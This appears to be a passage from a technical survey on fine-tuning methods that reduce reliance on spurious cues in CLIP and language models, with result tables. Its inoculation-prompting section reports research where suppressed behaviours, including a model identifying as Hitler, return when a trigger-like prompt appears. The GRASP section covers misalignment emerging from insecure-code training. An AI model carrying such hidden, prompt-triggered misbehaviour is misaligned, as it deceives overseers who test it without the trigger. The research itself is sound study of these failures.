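Suppose a picture of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.27 with "landbird on land", where D is 1.2, and 0.25 with "waterbird on land", where D is 1.1. With λ set to 10, the value Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use for Waterbirds, the adjusted similarities are about 0.04 and 0.10, so the correct group now scores much higher. The final prediction also uses an average over each class's prompts, but the example shows how a small difference in D can outweigh the original match between image and text.

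The method therefore relies heavily on its reference images. For Waterbirds, it used 224 images from the training set, 56 from each of four groups. A variant, DAT*, uses CLIP to predict the background of each reference image but still uses the image's class label. The researchers call both versions zero-shot because the model's weights do not change, but both need labelled examples of the task.

The table compares the methods on Waterbirds with the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy.

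| Method | Information about the spurious feature | Results from Ye and colleagues | Results from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero-shot | None | 27.6 / 88.6 | 31.9 / 83.7 |
| RoboShot | A language model suggests it | 48.1 / 79.8 | 45.2 / 64.4 |
| TIE | Its name, and its value in each test image | Not tested | 78.8 / 84.1 |
| TIE* | Its name | 39.1 / 87.6 | 61.6 / 79.0 |
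| SAGE | None | 47.8 / 90.2 | Not tested |
| DAT* | Its name, plus reference images with class labels | Not tested | 79.8 / 87.9 |
| Density-Aware Translation | Its name, plus reference images with labels for class and background | Not tested | 83.3 / 89.6 |

Density-Aware Translation raised worst-group accuracy by 51 points without lowering average accuracy. RoboShot also improved worst-group accuracy, but it lowered average accuracy by 9 to 19 points. The results vary by dataset and model. On CelebA, Density-Aware Translation raised the same model's worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 84.9%, but a smaller CLIP model did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.5%.

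The two studies' results for TIE* differ by over 20 points, so small differences between methods in separate papers mean little. The baseline is just as uncertain. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a large CLIP model on Waterbirds with no correction, about the same as the best result in the table. Their setup may differ in other ways, but class names and prompts could account for much of the gap between the baselines. When a debiasing method starts from a poor prompt, part of its improvement may come from compensating for that prompt.

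### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

The argument for zero-shot prediction assumes that a description in words tells the model what to do. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, challenged this assumption by searching for prompts that are unrelated to the task but still work well. A language model wrote 24 candidates in various styles and personas, and a filter rejected any that contained words connected to the task, such as "number", "calculate" and "proof" for mathematics. The researchers tested the candidates on labelled questions, had the language model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

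The next table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and story-based reasoning. The PromptWizard method automatically optimises a description of the task.

| Model | "Think step by step" prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

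Unrelated prompts matched or beat the task-aware ones on average for all four models. On GPQA, even prompts made mostly of gibberish did about as well as readable unrelated ones (55.2% versus 54.4% with Qwen3.5-27B).

These results don't show that a model can do a task without any description of it, because the model still saw each question, and a mathematics problem or a medical question usually makes clear what kind of answer it needs. The prompts also told the model to answer the user directly. A pair of SNLI sentences with no question attached makes the task much less clear, and CLIP can't classify a bird without class names. Earlier work by Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, which Batorski and colleagues cite, found that models could perform well on inference with irrelevant or misleading prompts. But the wording can matter a great deal, since accuracy fell by almost 17 points when Gao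 and colleagues shuffled the answer words in their inference prompt.

The premise that a prompt's words supply the task is therefore only partly right. A prompt may instead help the model recognise a task it has already learned, or change only the form of its answers. If the model learned the task from SNLI during instruction tuning, a familiar pair of sentences might also lead it to rely on SNLI's artefacts, even when the prompt describes the task carefully. High accuracy with a sensible prompt does not rule this out.

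The search also reintroduces labels, because it selects prompts by their accuracy on a benchmark. It can therefore favour wording that suits that benchmark's quirks. The prompts mostly transferred poorly to other benchmarks. For OLMo-3-7B, a prompt found on grade-school mathematics problems scored 89.7% on that benchmark, while one found on medical questions scored 14.2% on the same mathematics problems. Some of that gap may come from the answer format, since the medical questions require an option and the mathematics problems require a number. Anyone who tunes a prompt on labelled examples should test it on data from another source, as they would a fine-tuned model.

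## Can a model learn from labels and stay as robust?

Training on a dataset's labels raises accuracy on that dataset, but fine-tuning tends to reduce effective robustness, as it did with CLIP's linear probe, and can also lower accuracy on new data. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3%. Its average accuracy on ImageNetV2, sketches and renditions fell from 62.6% to 60.4%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 50.1% to 36.6%.

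An ordinary test set is a poor way to detect a loss of robustness. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted data.

### How robustness rises and then disappears

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Anders Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose at first, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

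These models' accuracy on the new data kept rising throughout, but it ended up no higher than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. CLIP can lose accuracy on such data, probably because it can already do the task before fine-tuning, while these classifiers started with an untrained output layer.

The robustness at the peak was not simply a by-product of lower ImageNet accuracy. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison, and the best of the robust models got 10% of those right, or 237 images. The researchers looked through them and saw no pattern.

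Andreassen and colleagues then tried to preserve the robustness until the end of training. One idea was that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining, so they mixed pretraining images back in. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 kept an ImageNet accuracy of 63%, compared with 39% without the extra images, but its effective robustness was no higher. Reusing the old output layer, by matching the new classes to ImageNet's, did not help either. Training on harder examples raised robustness but lowered final accuracy, and stopping training when robustness peaks also results in lower accuracy.

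### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to keep much of both. They fine-tune the zero-shot model as usual and then average its old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ are the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₁ are the weights after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The averaged model is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. The table gives percentage accuracies for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for the averaged versions.

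| Model | ImageNet | Average of five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| The same, averaged with zero-shot | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Image encoder and output layer fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, averaged with zero-shot | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Compared with earlier methods, averaging raised accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The averaged model in the last row beat the zero-shot model on all five shifts. These are raw accuracies, so the doubts about using ImageNet as the only reference for effective robustness do not apply. On six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, averaging raised accuracy by 2 to 23 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on the original data.

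Averaging helped the smaller model in *The Geometry of Robustness* less evenly. It raised the model's mean accuracy on the three shifts to 66.6%, above the zero-shot model's 62.6%, but the averaged model was still 2.5 points below the zero-shot model on renditions and on ImageNet-A.

The benefit of averaging is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes, and that each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. The fine-tuned model's scores usually determine the answer on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model's scores usually determine it on most of the shifted datasets.

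This explanation does not directly apply to a whole network, because its output is not a simple sum of its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than chance. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and seems to stay in the same region, so accuracy remains high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why accuracy stays high along this line.

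*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that the averaged model correctly classifies many shifted images that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models get wrong. Suppose that, for a sketch of an otter, the zero-shot model gives "seal" a score of 10, "otter" 9 and "beaver" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives "beaver" 10, "otter" 9 and "seal" 2. Both are wrong, but the average scores are 9 for "otter" and 6 for each of the others. If different spurious features mislead the two models, the averaged model still relies on those features, but it spreads its reliance over more of them, so each one does less harm.

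Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models by averaging the weights of early and late versions of a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The goal was to keep the model's answers varied, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to a dataset's spurious cues.

### Training the output layer first

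Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace much of the damage to the new output layer. While that layer is still random, training to correct its errors also changes the rest of the network.

A small example modeled on their proof shows how. Suppose a model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, from two properties of a picture, x₁ and x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which gives the perfect feature. In the training pictures, x₂ is always 0.

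A linear probe changes only v. It learns v = 1 and gives the correct output for every picture, old or new. Full fine-tuning that starts from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The training pictures contain no information about b₂, so it stays at 1. For a new picture with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

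The remedy is to train the output layer alone first and then the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning would then start from v = 1, where the training error is already zero, so it would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts. Average accuracy was 85.1% on the original datasets and 59.3% on the shifted ones for full fine-tuning, 82.9% and 66.2% for a linear probe, and 85.7% and 68.9% for the two-step method. Full fine-tuning with early stopping was still less accurate than the probe on the shifted datasets, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop.

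The theory applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. As it predicts, full fine-tuning beat the probe on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the shift is small because both closely reproduce the original datasets. A small shift may also explain why reusing the old output layer had no effect in Andreassen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

Other results fit this explanation less well. On DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues' probe scored 79.7% on unfamiliar styles, while full fine-tuning scored 55.5%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite order on the same collection, possibly because the pretrained models differed. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from an output layer that already worked well, built from CLIP's class names, and still lost almost 5 points under distribution shift, so a random output layer can't be the only cause of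 lost robustness.

If Kumar and colleagues are right, a fine-tuned model can fail on sketches without having learned any spurious feature, just because training changed some of its features and not others. Their explanation also gives another possible reason why prompt-based fine-tuning, which needs no new layer, was more robust than span prediction in question answering.

### Adding spurious descriptions to the captions

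Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, try to stop the model from learning spurious features in the first place. They start from a method called FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same contrastive training as in its pretraining and uses texts such as "a photo of a husky" as captions. StarFT adds three steps:

1. Ask a language model what might mislead an image classifier. GPT-3.5 named background, texture and resolution, and then supplied phrases such as "in the snow" and "on the beach".
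2. Attach a random phrase to each caption, regardless of what the picture shows.
3. Measure how strongly each picture matches the altered captions of the other classes, in both the original CLIP and the model in training, and penalise any difference between the two.

A picture of a husky in snow will match "a photo of a banana in the snow" slightly better than "a photo of a banana on the beach". If fine-tuning makes the model respond more strongly to snow, this difference grows and so does the penalty. The full training objective is

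loss = contrastive loss + λ × average over pictures of KL(q̃ ∥ q)

where q̃ and q are the probabilities that the original model and the new one assign to the altered captions, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and shrinks during training. Utama and colleagues' penalty for RoBERTa-large similarly held the model near its starting point, but it acted on the weights instead of the outputs.

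With the smaller CLIP model, StarFT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% on four distribution shifts, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% for standard fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-trained models on Waterbirds, without training on any of its pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP, 27.1% after standard fine-tuning and 40.2% after StarFT. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% for zero-shot CLIP to 90.1% with StarFT. StarFT improved robustness to a known spurious cue, but the model still misclassified most of the birds in its worst group.

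The spurious phrases contributed little to the results on the four shifts. The average was 60.6% without any penalty, 63.2% with the penalty applied to plain captions, 63.8% with random words added to the captions, and 64.2% with the spurious phrases in place of the random words. Most of the gain came from keeping the model's outputs close to those of zero-shot CLIP. Kim and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on Waterbirds, where the phrases about backgrounds might matter more.

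For someone who knows the cue and can label it, retraining on balanced data is more effective. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the last layer of a network on held-out data with equal numbers from every group, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Labels made the model more robust here because the balanced data removed the cue's predictive value. In Waterbirds, for example, the background no longer predicted the bird.

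### Telling the model to use the cue

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) train a language model with prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour, and leave that request out when they use the model.

In their test with a spurious feature, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4 and all others 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. One of the inoculation prompts was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

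Models trained with such a prompt did much better on the reversed test than models trained without one. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. When models were trained normally, adding a warning at test time that any review can have any rating made only a small difference.

As a control, Wichers and colleagues used instructions that named the wrong topic, saying that reviews about food, or about shoe size, had higher ratings. These worked much worse, so the instruction has to describe the cue, and using different prompts in training and testing is not enough to explain the benefit. Daniel Tan and colleagues found the same in a companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), where irrelevant prompts failed to stop a different unwanted behaviour. When Wichers and colleagues repeated their experiment with food as the cue and no list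 of topics, the method again beat the alternatives.

The likely explanation is that the instruction already makes the model favour ambiance, so the labels give it less reason to change. Wichers and colleagues express this in a rough model:

reliance after training = reliance before + k × (reliance that fits the labels − reliance the instruction causes before training)

The left side and the "before" term both refer to reliance without the instruction, and k is the share of the training's effect that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose reliance starts at 0.1 and the labels fit a reliance of 0.9, so ordinary training would raise it to 0.9. If the instruction alone raises reliance to 0.7, training adds only the remaining 0.2. With k at 0.8, the model ends at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 without the instruction. Consistent with this, prompts that made the untrained model rely more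 on ambiance also tended to work better for inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90.

The method requires knowing the cue before training. It also seems to tie the model's reliance on the cue to the prompt without removing it. When the researchers told the inoculated model to use ambiance, it relied on ambiance more than a normally trained model did. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models that never identified as Hitler without a system prompt did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt, and often when given close paraphrases of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training. A user who mentioned that ambiance matters might therefore bring back some of the reliance.

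### Finding the cue without naming it

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted pattern in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune normally and record the change in each adjusted weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single direction of each change. This is a pair of unit vectors, u and v, one for the matrix's output and one for its input.
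3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At every training step, remove that direction from the gradient g, the matrix of changes that the training examples call for:

   g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

For instance, if u and v both point along the first axis, this sets the top-left entry of g to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. The model keeps what it learned along that direction in pretraining, but fine-tuning can hardly add to it.

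The reasoning is that a pattern shared by all the training examples pushes the weights the same way every time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest direction approximates the unwanted pattern if the task is complex and the pattern affects the weights much more strongly than the task does.

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 59.1% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% with incoherent answers excluded. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, and performance on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. When the training data was bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

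The third test used financial advice from Reddit, written mostly by right-leaning writers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.40. The quality of the model's financial advice, rated on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

None of these experiments involved an input feature that predicts a label, like the word "cat" in SNLI, and the assumptions may well fail for such features. SNLI has many weak word cues, which probably don't share one direction, and a three-label task might be simple enough that the strongest direction belongs to the task itself.

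### Tests on named cues and tests on shifts

The methods differ in what the user must know about the cue and in whether anyone has checked that the model relies on it less.

| Method | What the user must know | What the tests above measured |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | Nothing | Natural shifts only |
| Training the output layer first | Nothing | Natural shifts only |
| StarFT | General types of cue, such as background | Natural shifts, and backgrounds in Waterbirds |
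| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | The cue, and its value in the held-out examples used for retraining | Backgrounds in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA |
| Inoculation prompts | The cue, well enough to describe it | Ambiance and food in restaurant reviews |
| GRASP | Nothing | Unwanted behaviour outside the training task |

Higher accuracy on distribution shifts does not guarantee that a model relies less on a particular spurious cue. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, FLYP without the StarFT penalty raised average accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts slightly above zero-shot CLIP's, from 59.5% to 60.6%, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.9% to 21.5%. Papers on newer CLIP methods still rely heavily on distribution-shift tests. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) evaluates its method on distribution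 shifts and on transfer to other datasets.

Weight averaging could be tested directly on text with little extra work, because Utama and colleagues' experiment already includes a prompted RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning. Averaging the two sets of weights and testing the result on HANS would show whether the method reduces reliance on word overlap or only helps with new kinds of data.
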